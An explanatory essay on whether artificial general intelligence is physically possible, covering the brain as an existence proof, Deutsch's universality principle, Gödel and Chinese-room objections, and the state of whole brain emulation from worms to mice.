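Parents who raise a child produce a general intelligence, but not an artificial one. Turing had to draw this distinction in 1950 when he was deciding which machines could take part in his test. He wanted to allow every engineering technique, including largely experimental methods whose users couldn't explain how the machine worked, but to exclude "men born in the usual manner". However, engineers might one day rear a complete person from a single skin cell. Turing thought this would deserve the highest praise but wouldn't count as constructing a thinking machine. He therefore decided not to allow every technique and admitted only digital computers.

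Biologists have since come closer to his example. A team in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep from an udder cell in 1996, and in 2013 researchers in Vienna reported growing pea-sized pieces of human brain tissue from stem cells. If a laboratory grew a whole working brain only by keeping the tissue alive while the cells' own genes arranged it, the process would resemble a pregnancy. "Artificial" would be an odd word for that brain, but it would fit one in which engineers had chosen which cells to connect.

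A system should count as artificial if the procedure that arranges its working parts came from people rather than from biological inheritance. By this test, a cloned brain is natural, and a neural network is artificial even if nobody understands how it works. Requiring the makers to arrange the parts themselves would exclude today's neural networks, because engineers write only a learning procedure, which then sets billions of connection strengths.

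We have reason to believe that people could in principle build what nature grows, because the laws of physics don't depend on an object's origin. If two objects have the same parts in the same state, they behave alike, even if one grew in a womb and the other came from a factory. An AGI wouldn't have to duplicate a particular brain in every detail, which is impossible because quantum mechanics forbids perfect copying of an unknown quantum state. Living brains constantly replace their molecules while people go on thinking, so intelligence can't depend on every microscopic detail.

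A more serious doubt is that the laws of physics may permit something that people have no means of making. A star like the Sun forms from about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms of gas, which no engineer will collect. The premise holds only because "in principle" sets no limit on resources. The brain is a much more encouraging case, because one grows in the womb from a single cell in nine months, at body temperature and from ordinary nutrients.

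### A living copy, another material, a program

How much the brain proves depends on the kind of AGI in question. For each kind, the table gives the extra premise needed and an example of someone who could accept the argument from the brain but reject that premise.

| Kind of AGI | Extra premise | Who might reject it |
|---|---|---|
| A living copy of a brain | People can guide living cells into the arrangement of a working brain | Someone who thinks that only natural development can produce that arrangement |
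| A machine of another material | Other materials can support the interactions on which human abilities depend, or different ones that work as well | Someone who thinks that intelligence needs the chemistry of living tissue |
| A program on a digital computer | Computation can reproduce everything that the brain contributes to those abilities, at a useful speed | Penrose, who thinks that human understanding involves something no algorithm can do |

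A living copy of the brain needs the least further proof, because cells already form brains during pregnancy. Engineers would still have to show that they could direct the process.

Philosophers often use a thought experiment about gradual replacement to argue that a machine made of another material could do what the brain does. A surgeon replaces one neuron with a device that responds to inputs with the same signals the neuron would have sent, so the neighbouring neurons and the patient carry on as before. The surgeon then replaces the next neuron, and continues until every neuron has been replaced and the patient still behaves normally. The reasoning is sound if such a device is possible, but that is a large assumption. Neurons respond to hormones, change the strength of their connections and grow new ones, and the device would have to do all of this or compensate for not doing it. Cochlear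 implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve directly in people whose inner ears don't work, show that a device can replace a small part of the system at the edge of the brain.

According to the page *John Searle* on Norman Nason's website, the philosopher says that nothing in principle prevents people from building a thinking machine without biological parts, since "human beings are thinking machines". But humans are made of biological parts, so their example doesn't show that a machine without such parts could think. Searle also needs the premise that other materials could have whatever causal powers enable brains to think.

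Searle is best known for denying that a program could understand anything merely by running. He could therefore accept the argument from the brain for a machine made of another material and reject it for a program. But a program that matched every human ability would be an AGI even if Searle were right that it understood nothing. The usual reason for thinking a program could match those abilities is Deutsch's claim that a computer can simulate any finite physical system.

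### What the brain's measurements bound

An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms. In 2009 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues reported that the brains of four men contained an average of 86 billion neurons and about as many other cells. They broke the tissue down into a uniform liquid and counted the cell nuclei in samples of it. Common estimates put the number of connections between neurons at around 100 trillion. The brain runs on about 20 watts, a fifth of the roughly 100 watts a resting adult uses.

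These figures show what is physically sufficient for running a general intelligence. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the minimum power needed is no more than that, or about 100 watts if the body counts as part of the system. The brain's mass and number of parts likewise set upper bounds on the minimum needed. General intelligence therefore doesn't require a planet-sized machine or the output of a star.

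General intelligence may require much less than a whole human brain. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half the brain in children with severe epilepsy, and some of these children grow up to talk, study and hold jobs. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists constraints on the brain that artificial systems might escape, including cell count, energy, memory capacity and the speed at which signals travel. Even so, the first AGI that engineers build might need a million times the brain's 20 watts, or 20 megawatts, which is what a large data centre uses.

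Matching the figures would not be enough to produce intelligence, because the arrangement of the neurons also matters. Herculano-Houzel's team later counted about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number, but nearly all of them were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

The brain's weight and power use also don't limit how much effort it could take to find a design. Suppose the lock with 100 on-off switches is open but its switches are covered. An onlooker can see that some setting works and can weigh the lock, but is no closer to knowing which setting it is. Neuroscientists can uncover part of the brain's design, so the brain may supply ideas as well as proof. We can't determine how much those ideas shorten the search by measuring the brain's weight or power use.

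### The body, the upbringing and the culture

The working example of general intelligence includes more than a brain. A newborn baby has nearly all the neurons it will ever have, but it can do almost nothing that definitions of AGI require. To become a well-educated adult, it needs about twenty years of experience in a body, among people who talk to it and teach it.

The energy involved is still modest. Over twenty years, a brain running on 20 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. The whole body, at 100 watts, uses about 17,500, enough to supply a typical British home with electricity for six or seven years. But these figures leave out the energy used by parents, teachers and the people who worked out what the teachers know. Hassabis suggests testing an AI by training it only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Einstein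 had more than two centuries of physics to build on, and his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, pointed him to the geometry he needed.

Researchers dispute how much the body contributes to intelligence. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) calls the belief that intelligence is all in the brain a fallacy of AI research, and cites evidence from psychology and linguistics that people base many abstract concepts on bodily experience. Landgrebe and Smith similarly attribute human intelligence to the whole organism in its natural and social environment. Some evidence on the other side comes from children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that can prevent them from ever walking. Many of them develop language and reasoning normally, so a full range of movement isn't necessary, although these children still have senses and families.

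None of this makes AGI physically impossible, because engineers could give a machine sensors, a body and teachers. But an adult human brain has already had all that help, so its weight of 1.4 kilograms and power use of 20 watts don't account for everything that contributed to its general intelligence.

### Flight, fusion and the transistor

Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone achieved it. Leonardo da Vinci drew machines with flapping wings in the 1480s, and the Wright brothers made their first powered flight on 17 December 1903. Two years earlier, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a machine able to carry even one man wherever he pleased would require a new metal or a new force. He knew that birds could fly, but also that size is a disadvantage in flight. Doubling a bird's length, height and width multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area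 by only four. Birds proved that something the size of a bird could fly, but concluding that a machine large enough to carry a person could also fly required a further premise.

The premise turned out to be true because lift grows with the square of speed, and a petrol engine could drive a machine fast enough. The Wrights also used propellers for propulsion instead of flapping wings. Copying birds more closely proved much harder. In 2010 a University of Toronto team flew a human-powered aircraft with flapping wings for about nineteen seconds.

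The Sun is an existence proof of energy from nuclear fusion. The astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that stars shine by turning hydrogen into helium, and by 1939 Hans Bethe had worked out the main reactions. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Controlled fusion has taken far longer. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California used lasers to deliver 2.05 megajoules to a fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. No fusion power station yet supplies electricity commercially.

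One reason is that engineers can't use the Sun's method. The Sun's gravity holds its fuel together, and its size makes up for a very slow reaction, which releases less than 300 watts per cubic metre even at the centre. The main reactor designs on Earth need a much faster reaction, at around ten times the temperature of the Sun's core.

As an existence proof, the brain is more like a bird than the Sun, because it is small and works at ordinary temperatures. But the history of fusion is a reason to be less confident about when AGI will arrive. Physicists have known how the Sun produces energy since 1939 and still can't run a power station on fusion. Nobody has a comparable account of how the brain produces intelligence.

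Engineers have also built things that had no natural model. Nothing known in nature amplifies an electrical signal with a solid crystal, as a transistor does. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on such a device in 1925, and John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first working transistor at Bell Labs in December 1947, with the help of the quantum theory of electrons in solids. So an invention can be possible, and its inventors can have good reason to try, without an existence proof. If the argument from the brain failed, AGI might still be possible under known science, but the evidence for that would have to come from a theory or from the machines themselves.

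## The argument that a computer can do what a brain does

Most people who expect AGI expect it to be a program on a digital computer, but the existence of brains doesn't show that such a program is possible. The argument that it is possible might be made from a principle in physics, that a general-purpose computer can simulate any finite physical system. If the principle holds and a brain is a finite physical system, then some program behaves as a brain does. David Deutsch is the best-known defender of this argument. The principle is easy to confuse with the Church-Turing thesis, an older claim about pencil-and-paper calculation. That thesis has stronger support, but it doesn't imply that a program can behave as a brain does.

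### The Church-Turing thesis and Deutsch's principle

In 1936 Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church each tried to make the idea of an algorithm exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that they meant methods a person could carry out with only pencil and paper. The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every such method. At the time, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing was describing that person's work.

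Turing supported the thesis by listing the limits of a person calculating by hand, who can distinguish only finitely many symbols, take in only so many squares of paper at a glance, and have only finitely many relevant states of mind. He showed that a Turing machine can do any calculation that a person with these limits can do. Church's definition of computability looked quite different but turned out to cover the same functions, and nobody has found an accepted counterexample since. None of this proves the thesis, and Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, quote Turing's opinion that all arguments for the thesis are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition".

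The Church-Turing thesis covers what a person can do by following written instructions that require no insight. Most of what brains do isn't like this, including recognising a friend's face and thinking up a new proof. Someone could therefore accept the thesis and still deny that any program could do these things.

*Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) states the principle that a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system". These systems include anything people could experiment on. A machine operates by finite means if it works in steps, only a finite part of it moves or affects the motion at each step, and a finite rule determines the motion. A simulation is perfect if every experiment on the machine's output has the same probability of giving each result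 as the corresponding experiment on the original system.

Turing's machine can't meet this standard in classical physics. Classical objects vary continuously, so they have more possible states than there are finite inputs to put on the tape. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, which can meet the standard. AGI needs only an approximate simulation. The universality of computation, which Stephen Wolfram also proposed in 1985, holds that one general-purpose computer can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy. An ordinary computer is enough, because quantum computers and Turing machines can compute the same functions of whole numbers and differ only in speed (Deutsch 2018, *The Mathematicians’ Misconception*).

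Deutsch thinks that Turing's conjecture was about physics. When he argued for this in Oxford, the logician Robin Gandy, who had worked with Turing, told him, "I've never heard such a load of rubbish in my life." The historical evidence favours Gandy, because Turing's analysis relies on the limits of a human clerk. But this history doesn't affect whether AGI is possible, which depends only on the physical principle.

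### From physics to a program

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A human brain, together with whatever parts of the body and surroundings affect its working, is a finite physical system.
2. A general-purpose computer can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy.
3. A computer running a good enough simulation of a brain, and connected to suitable senses and limbs, would have the abilities of a person with that brain.
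4. Therefore some program would be an AGI, given enough time and memory.

A brain is clearly finite in size, but the first premise also requires it to have a finite number of distinguishable states, however large. Deutsch cites a result from black hole thermodynamics that limits the number of states of anything inside a surface of area A to exp(Ac³/4ℏG), where c is the speed of light, ℏ is the reduced Planck constant and G is the gravitational constant. For a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres, which could hold a brain, the limit is about exp(1.2 × 10⁶⁸). Specifying one of these states would take about 1.7 × 10⁶⁸ bits.

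The third premise doesn't require the simulation to predict what a particular person will do. Small errors may grow, as they do in weather forecasts, so a simulated mathematician might soon have different thoughts from the original. A weather simulation can produce realistic weather even if it puts next month's rain on the wrong day. Similarly, the simulated mathematician has to prove theorems as well as the real one does, but not necessarily the same theorems.

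Landgrebe and Smith reject a similar argument but accept much of it. They say they are not claiming that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its equations are known. Their main objection is that nobody can obtain the brain's equations and starting state. That would stop us from finding the program, but it doesn't show that no such program exists.

### Deutsch's 2012 essay

Deutsch applied the principle to AGI in an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, and the Oxford Martin School (2012) published an abridged version. He wrote that AGI "must be possible" because some program can emulate, in arbitrarily fine detail, everything the laws of physics require objects to do. He also wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been.

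Universality does not show what the program is, and Deutsch blamed the lack of progress on bad philosophy. In his view, people are distinctive because they can create new explanations, which they do by guessing and criticising their guesses, as the philosopher Karl Popper described. He argued that until programmers have a theory of how this guessing works, they don't know what they are trying to write. He said that treating an AGI as a machine that turns rewards and punishments into ideas is like trying to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours. Yet he thought it plausible that "just a single idea" was missing, partly because human and chimpanzee DNA differ so little.

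The claim that there had been no progress was contentious even at the time. The LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* objects that probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts bear on one another, were a very important advance. Whether the claim holds today depends almost entirely on how AGI is defined. Systems have progressed rapidly since 2023 on the ten-ability score that Hendrycks and his colleagues devised, but Deutsch would not accept such a score as a measure. In TNO's 2022 interview *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI*, he called AI and AGI "almost the opposite of one another", because AI has to do what its programmers want and creative people are disobedient. His argument that AGI is possible doesn't depend on any of this, since it applies to whatever a brain does, creative or not.

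### A conjecture about physics

In his 1985 paper, Deutsch proved that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any system that obeys quantum theory and has a finite-dimensional state space, which roughly means finitely many distinguishable states. He sometimes describes the principle as proven, but the proof depends on those two conditions. Whether all finite systems in nature meet them, he wrote, "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better. In his 2018 talk he added that quantum theory won't be the final theory in physics.

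The universality of computation is therefore a well-supported conjecture about physics, not a theorem. Deutsch compares it to the conservation of energy. No single observation could refute either principle, because an apparent failure might have another explanation. A critic would have to show that a well-tested theory contradicts it.

Theorists have looked for such contradictions, and Copeland and Shagrir review several. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying a standard equation can start in a computable state and develop into one that no Turing machine can calculate, though nobody knows whether the starting state is physically possible. István Németi and colleagues in Budapest proposed leaving a computer on Earth to run a program while an observer flies into a slowly rotating black hole. Gravity would slow the observer's time so much that the computer's endless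 future would pass within perhaps an hour of it. The computer would send a signal if the program stopped, so an observer who had received none by the end of that hour would know that the program never stops. This would solve the halting problem, provided the computer really did run for ever.

Copeland and Shagrir conclude that there is "not a shred of evidence" against even the strongest form of the principle, that a Turing machine can calculate every aspect of every physical system's behaviour. But they think it "most premature" to call that form true. Their caution is reasonable for a claim about the whole universe, but the argument for AGI only requires the principle to hold for warm, wet tissue, which physicists have studied far more closely than the inside of a black hole. A counterexample found only in such exotic conditions would refute the general principle without making any difference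 to brains.

### The cost of simulating every particle

The principle sets no limit on how long a simulation may take. A separate conjecture about speed, the extended Church-Turing thesis, is that an ordinary computer with a source of random numbers can simulate any reasonable computing device with at most a polynomial increase in the number of steps. Many researchers think quantum computers are a counterexample. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method for splitting a whole number into its prime factors in polynomial time, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for ordinary computers.

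The difficulty comes from the way quantum states combine. Take n particles, each with two possible states, 0 and 1. The joint state is

|ψ⟩ = Σ cₓ|x⟩,

where x runs through all 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits and each cₓ is a complex number. A naive simulation stores every one of these numbers. The table assumes 16 bytes for each.

| Two-state particles | Numbers to store | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 17 gigabytes |
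| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 18 petabytes |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³¹ bytes |
| 300 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 3 × 10⁹¹ bytes |

A good laptop could hold the quantum state of 30 two-state particles. For 300, it would have to store more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Landgrebe and Smith estimate that the brain has roughly 10²⁶ particles. Even if each had only two states, the count of numbers to store would be about 3 × 10²⁵ digits long. A quantum computer could represent the state with one qubit per particle, but it would need about 10²⁶ qubits.

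Supporters of the argument think a computer could simulate a brain using a much coarser description than this, perhaps one of neurons and the strengths of their connections. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections took ten four-byte numbers to describe, the whole description would fit into 4 petabytes, less than a quarter of what the table gives for 50 particles.

One reason to expect this is the brain's constant turnover of molecules. Another is that contact with the surroundings quickly destroys delicate quantum states. In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that such states in neurons would last less than a trillionth of a second, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. If he is right, the simulation can leave out most of the numbers in the naive method.

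Programmers can already run an old video game on a new computer by writing software that reproduces the old chip's instructions without simulating its electrons. But engineers designed the chip so that the exact behaviour of its electrons wouldn't matter. Brains evolved without that constraint, so some chemical detail inside neurons may turn out to be essential to how a brain works.

Rapaport gives a further reason, which doesn't depend on biology. He distinguishes simulating a behaviour, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, from emulating it, which means using the same method as the original. An AGI only needs to simulate human intelligence, and its outputs only have to fall within the human range, not match a particular person's.

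The argument is weaker for a simulation of neurons and connections than for one of every particle. Physics supports the claim that a particle simulation would work, but nobody could ever run one. A simulation of neurons and connections might be practical to run, but Deutsch's principle doesn't guarantee that it would work. Whether it would is an empirical question about how brains produce intelligence.

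### What neural networks can represent

Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, which don't simulate the physics of a brain. Some people therefore appeal to the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved an early version in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White.

The theorem applies to a network with a single layer of k units between its inputs and its outputs. Each unit multiplies the inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and puts the total through a fixed curve σ. The outputs are weighted sums of the results. In symbols, the network computes g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b), where x is the list of inputs, A and C contain the weights, and b contains the constants. Suppose that σ is continuous and isn't a polynomial. Then for every continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K, and every margin of error ε > 0, there are some k, A,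 b and C for which

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in K.

The case of one input shows why. If σ is an S-shaped curve, a unit with large weights acts almost like a step. Two opposite steps make a block, and enough narrow blocks can follow any continuous curve, like the bars of a chart. With many inputs, the number of blocks can be enormous. Dividing each of 100 inputs into ten intervals gives 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Useful networks are far smaller because the functions people care about have patterns that a network can use, but the theorem doesn't guarantee such patterns.

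The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Landgrebe and Smith make this point, and they accept that the ability to represent functions "is not the bottleneck". They also object that the theorem covers only fixed functions on bounded regions, while people face open and changing situations. The restriction to bounded regions isn't very serious, because eyes and ears respond only to a limited range of signals. The restriction to fixed functions is more serious, because people don't compute a fixed function of what they see and hear. Someone who hears the same question on Monday and on Tuesday may give different answers. A network could take the brain's current state as a further input and compute the next state, but small errors might then build up from step to step, and the theorem doesn't limit how large they become.

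The universal approximation theorem adds little to the case for AGI. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, and nobody regards that as evidence that polynomials will become intelligent. At most, the universal approximation theorem is a reply to critics who say that a neural network is the wrong kind of object to represent intelligent behaviour.

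### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that one of Kurt Gödel's theorems shows that minds are not machines. Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). If the argument worked, it would refute the premise that a computer can simulate whatever brains do.

Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems mechanically. For any such system F that includes enough arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so. That would amount to proving that G is false, so F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is therefore true.

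Lucas applied this to a machine that supposedly matches a human mathematician. The machine follows rules, so the theorems it can produce are those of some formal system F. If F is consistent, the machine can't prove G, but the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. Lucas concluded that the mathematician can do something the machine can't, and that the same reasoning works against any other machine.

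The usual reply, which Hilary Putnam made in 1960, is that the mathematician has shown only that G is true if F is consistent, which the machine can also prove. To show that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent, and nobody could check this for a program complicated enough to match a human mind. Even experts misjudge much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system of logic as a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that it contained a contradiction.

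Penrose replies that mathematicians get things right because they can see that their basic methods are sound. If so, no program that they could recognise as sound would capture those methods. But a program might capture them without anyone being able to recognise that it was sound. Penrose finds this implausible, though it seems more plausible now that programmers routinely train neural networks whose workings they can't follow. Those networks also make mistakes, as mathematicians do, and the limit set by Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems.

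According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel complained that Turing's analysis ignored the fact that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing", so the number of its distinguishable states might increase without limit. This could be true of an immortal mathematician, but a human brain has a finite size and lifespan, and a program that learns also develops.

Arguments from uncomputability can't rule out a program that matches a person over a finite lifetime. Suppose a table listed a good reply to every possible message of 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 100. The table would have 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, entries, and a simple program could look them up. A larger table could cover whole conversations, with each reply depending on everything said before it. Nobody could build such tables, but they are finite, so the programs exist in the mathematical sense. The useful question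 is whether a program of manageable size could do as well, and Gödel's theorem isn't about size.

### Penrose's new physics

Penrose thinks that the brain produces understanding by a physical process that no computer can simulate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that this process takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. They think that quantum states in the tubes build up and then collapse under the influence of gravity, and that a future theory will show that the collapse isn't computable. The paper *Fundamental Physics and Computation* uses the name "Scarpellini–Penrose thesis" for the general idea that some physical phenomena have computational power beyond any Turing machine's.

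Such a process would count against the known-science claim, because it depends on an undiscovered law. Quantum computation in the brain would be much less damaging to the claim. Ordinary computers can compute everything that quantum computers can, so the program would still exist, though it might run too slowly to be useful without quantum hardware. Deutsch, who helped to found the theory of quantum computation, doubts that the brain uses it. He answered "No" when Horgan asked him, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, whether a solution to consciousness would have something to do with quantum mechanics.

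The evidence for Penrose's proposal is thin. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed Tegmark's calculation in 2002 and estimated that quantum states in microtubules could last for ten to a hundred microseconds. That is still far shorter than a thought, and lasting longer wouldn't make a quantum state uncomputable. No experiment has found an uncomputable process in nature. Penrose expects one in the brain mainly because of the argument from Gödel's theorem, so the weaknesses of that argument also weaken the case for his proposal.

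### Searle and the Chinese room

John Searle objects that a simulation of a mind isn't a mind. In his best-known thought experiment, from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules and passes back answers that a native speaker might have given. The person is doing what a computer does when it runs a program but still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

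Many critics reply that the room as a whole understands Chinese even though the person doesn't. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rulebook, and so become the whole system, and still not understand a word. He also considers a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is very close to what Deutsch has in mind. Searle imagines the person working a network of water pipes whose valves stand for the connections between neurons, and he sees no understanding of Chinese there either.

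Searle's Chinese room thought experiment assumes answers as good as a native speaker's, so even if Searle is right, it doesn't count against AGI defined by its abilities. His objection would matter if the definition also required understanding or consciousness, and it bears on whether an AGI could suffer. Penrose's objection is more of a threat because he denies that computation could reproduce even the outward effects of understanding.

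Searle also complained that people have always compared the mind to the latest technology, including steam engines and telegraph systems, and that the computer is one more metaphor. Deutsch replied in the essay published by the Oxford Martin School that universality is not a metaphor, because it follows from the known laws of physics. Deutsch is right about behaviour, but a computer can also simulate a stomach, and nobody concludes that digestion is essentially a computer program. Universality supports the claim that a program could do what a mind does, but it leaves open whether a mind is a program.

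### Flight simulators and brain tissue

Colin Hales, an engineer and neuroscientist, takes the point about simulation further in The Conversation's *The modern phlogiston*. A computer that models fire doesn't burst into flames. Hales thinks that AGI researchers who rely on computers are making the same mistake as someone who keeps building flight simulators in the hope of reaching London. He proposes building artificial brain tissue from inorganic materials, with the same physics as cognition. It would reproduce both the nerve impulses that neurons send one another and the electromagnetic fields through which, he argues, they also interact.

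His examples work because fire and flight consist of physical changes, such as heat or movement from one city to another. For other activities, a simulation gives the same result as the real thing. A simulated calculator that adds two numbers has really added them, and a simulated chess player's moves are legal moves in a real game. Flying an airliner involves both kinds of activity. No program can provide the lift of a wing, but an autopilot, a computer connected to the controls, can do much of the pilot's work. The brain's contribution to human abilities is more like the pilot's than the wing's, because the brain affects the world mainly by sending signals to muscles and glands, and electronic devices can already make muscles contract.

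The electromagnetic fields don't change this. If they affect when neurons fire, a simulation has to include them, which requires more computation but doesn't make it impossible. Hales could still be right about engineering, because a device that produces the fields directly might be much more efficient than a computer that calculates them. He doesn't doubt that AGI is possible, and his artificial tissue would be a way to build it without any new law of nature.

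## Whether a working model of the brain can be obtained

Even if some program would behave as a brain does, people may never find it. The most direct approach would be to copy a real brain in software. Supporters expect better scanners and computers to make this possible, while the most determined critics think nobody will ever have an adequate model to run.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) sets out the case for copying the brain in three premises and a conclusion. He uses "AI" for any artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human.

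1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Emulating a brain here means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention could keep such an emulation from being built.

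Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ seems to be a machine in this sense, and he sees little evidence that the brain is different. Someone who believes, as Descartes did, that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain can reject the first premise, and Chalmers doesn't consider that question entirely settled. The third premise is nearly true by definition, because an emulation reproduces human behaviour and he measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

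The second premise makes a claim about time, and Chalmers supports it in two ways. He appeals to the principle that a computer can simulate any physical system as closely as anyone likes, but this gives no reason to expect a simulated brain soon, or ever. He also says that scientists keep learning more about biological machines and getting better at simulating them, with no sign of a limit. This second argument does bear on timing, but it extrapolates from past progress.

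By "before long", Chalmers means within centuries. In 2010 he thought it more likely than not that human-level AI would arrive by some route before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years. He also admits that the line between a defeater and a missing capacity is blurry. If an emulation cost more than any government would ever pay, one could say either that people had the capacity but a defeater kept them from using it, or that they never had it.

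### Scanning, interpretation and simulation

Whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces a particular brain's working from a detailed scan of it. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up the first detailed plan for it after a workshop in Oxford in 2007. The work has three stages:

- **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope.
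- **Interpretation.** Software follows each cell from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions between neurons), identifies the types of cell and estimates quantities such as the strength of each connection.
- **Simulation.** A computer works out each neuron's next state from its present state and its inputs, and repeats this many times a second. It also has to simulate a body and surroundings, or connect the brain to real ones.

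The brain's state x changes according to x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is sensory input, and the brain's output is g(x(t)). An emulation has to follow the same rule f, not just produce the same output.

The method is attractive because it may not require a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that engineers need only a database of the brain's low-level details and the "local update rules" that change its state from moment to moment. But engineers who don't understand how a brain works may not know which chemical details they can safely leave out.

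Small errors would make a copy drift away from the original, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically in this way. They therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The copy would then behave in a way that the original might have.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that extensions of existing technology could achieve all this, though they called much of their plan speculative. Six years later, Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) still described the project as "far outside current capabilities". His model gave a significant chance of success before 2064, if emulation is feasible at all.

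### Worm, fly and mouse

A connectome is a map of the connections among an animal's neurons. The neuron counts below come from the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025), a survey of the field by neuroscientists and engineers.

| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | Working models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | Complete | Parts of the nervous system, some with a simulated body |
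| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete | The whole brain, with very simple neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | Small pieces | Regions of the brain, partly from averaged data |
| Human | about 86 billion | Small pieces | None that behaves like a person's brain |

Biologists published the worm's connectome in 1986, but forty years later they still can't simulate a whole worm. The Transmitter (2026), a neuroscience magazine, points out that researchers have since profiled the genes active in every cell of the worm and have recorded and stimulated single neurons throughout its nervous system. But these datasets are too small for anyone to model the whole animal from the interactions among its neurons, and they come from different worms. The best models cover only part of the system. In 2024 a team in Beijing modelled 136 of the neurons and connected them to a simulated body, and the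 simulated worm zigzagged towards food as real ones do.

A simulation of the fly brain shows how much a map of its neural connections, called a connectome, can provide. Philip Shiu and his colleagues connected simulated neurons according to this map and had each one add up incoming signals and fire when the total passed a threshold. When they switched on the neurons that detect sugar, the simulation activated neurons that make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed. This is an impressive result for such crude neurons, but the model reproduces only a few reflexes, doesn't learn, and leaves out hormones.

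In 2025, an American project published a map of about one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing some 500 million synapses. A whole mouse brain is more than 400 times larger. That year, the Allen Institute in Seattle and its Japanese partners ran a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, but they built it from data on many animals, so it isn't a copy of any one mouse's cortex.

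A connectome is not a working emulation, because the same wiring can behave in different ways. Suppose two neurons connect to each other. If both connections excite, one active neuron switches the other on and both may stay active. If both connections inhibit, the more active neuron silences the other. A map that shows only where the connections are can't distinguish these cases. In lobsters and crabs, a circuit of about 30 neurons controls part of the stomach. Chemicals released nearby can switch the circuit from one rhythm to another without changing its wiring.

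To find out how the neurons behave, researchers need recordings from a living brain. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* (2025), an announcement of the survey, sets the standard at recording more than 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, and reports that no experiment has met it in any animal while detecting every impulse of every neuron. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, likewise describes extraordinary advances in mapping structure but continuing difficulty in collecting data on function.

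Even mapping a brain is expensive. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million to image and another $7–21 billion for people to check. The checking alone comes to $100–300 a neuron. At $100 a neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. The price may fall a long way, since it has already dropped from an estimated $16,500 a neuron for the original worm map to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae.

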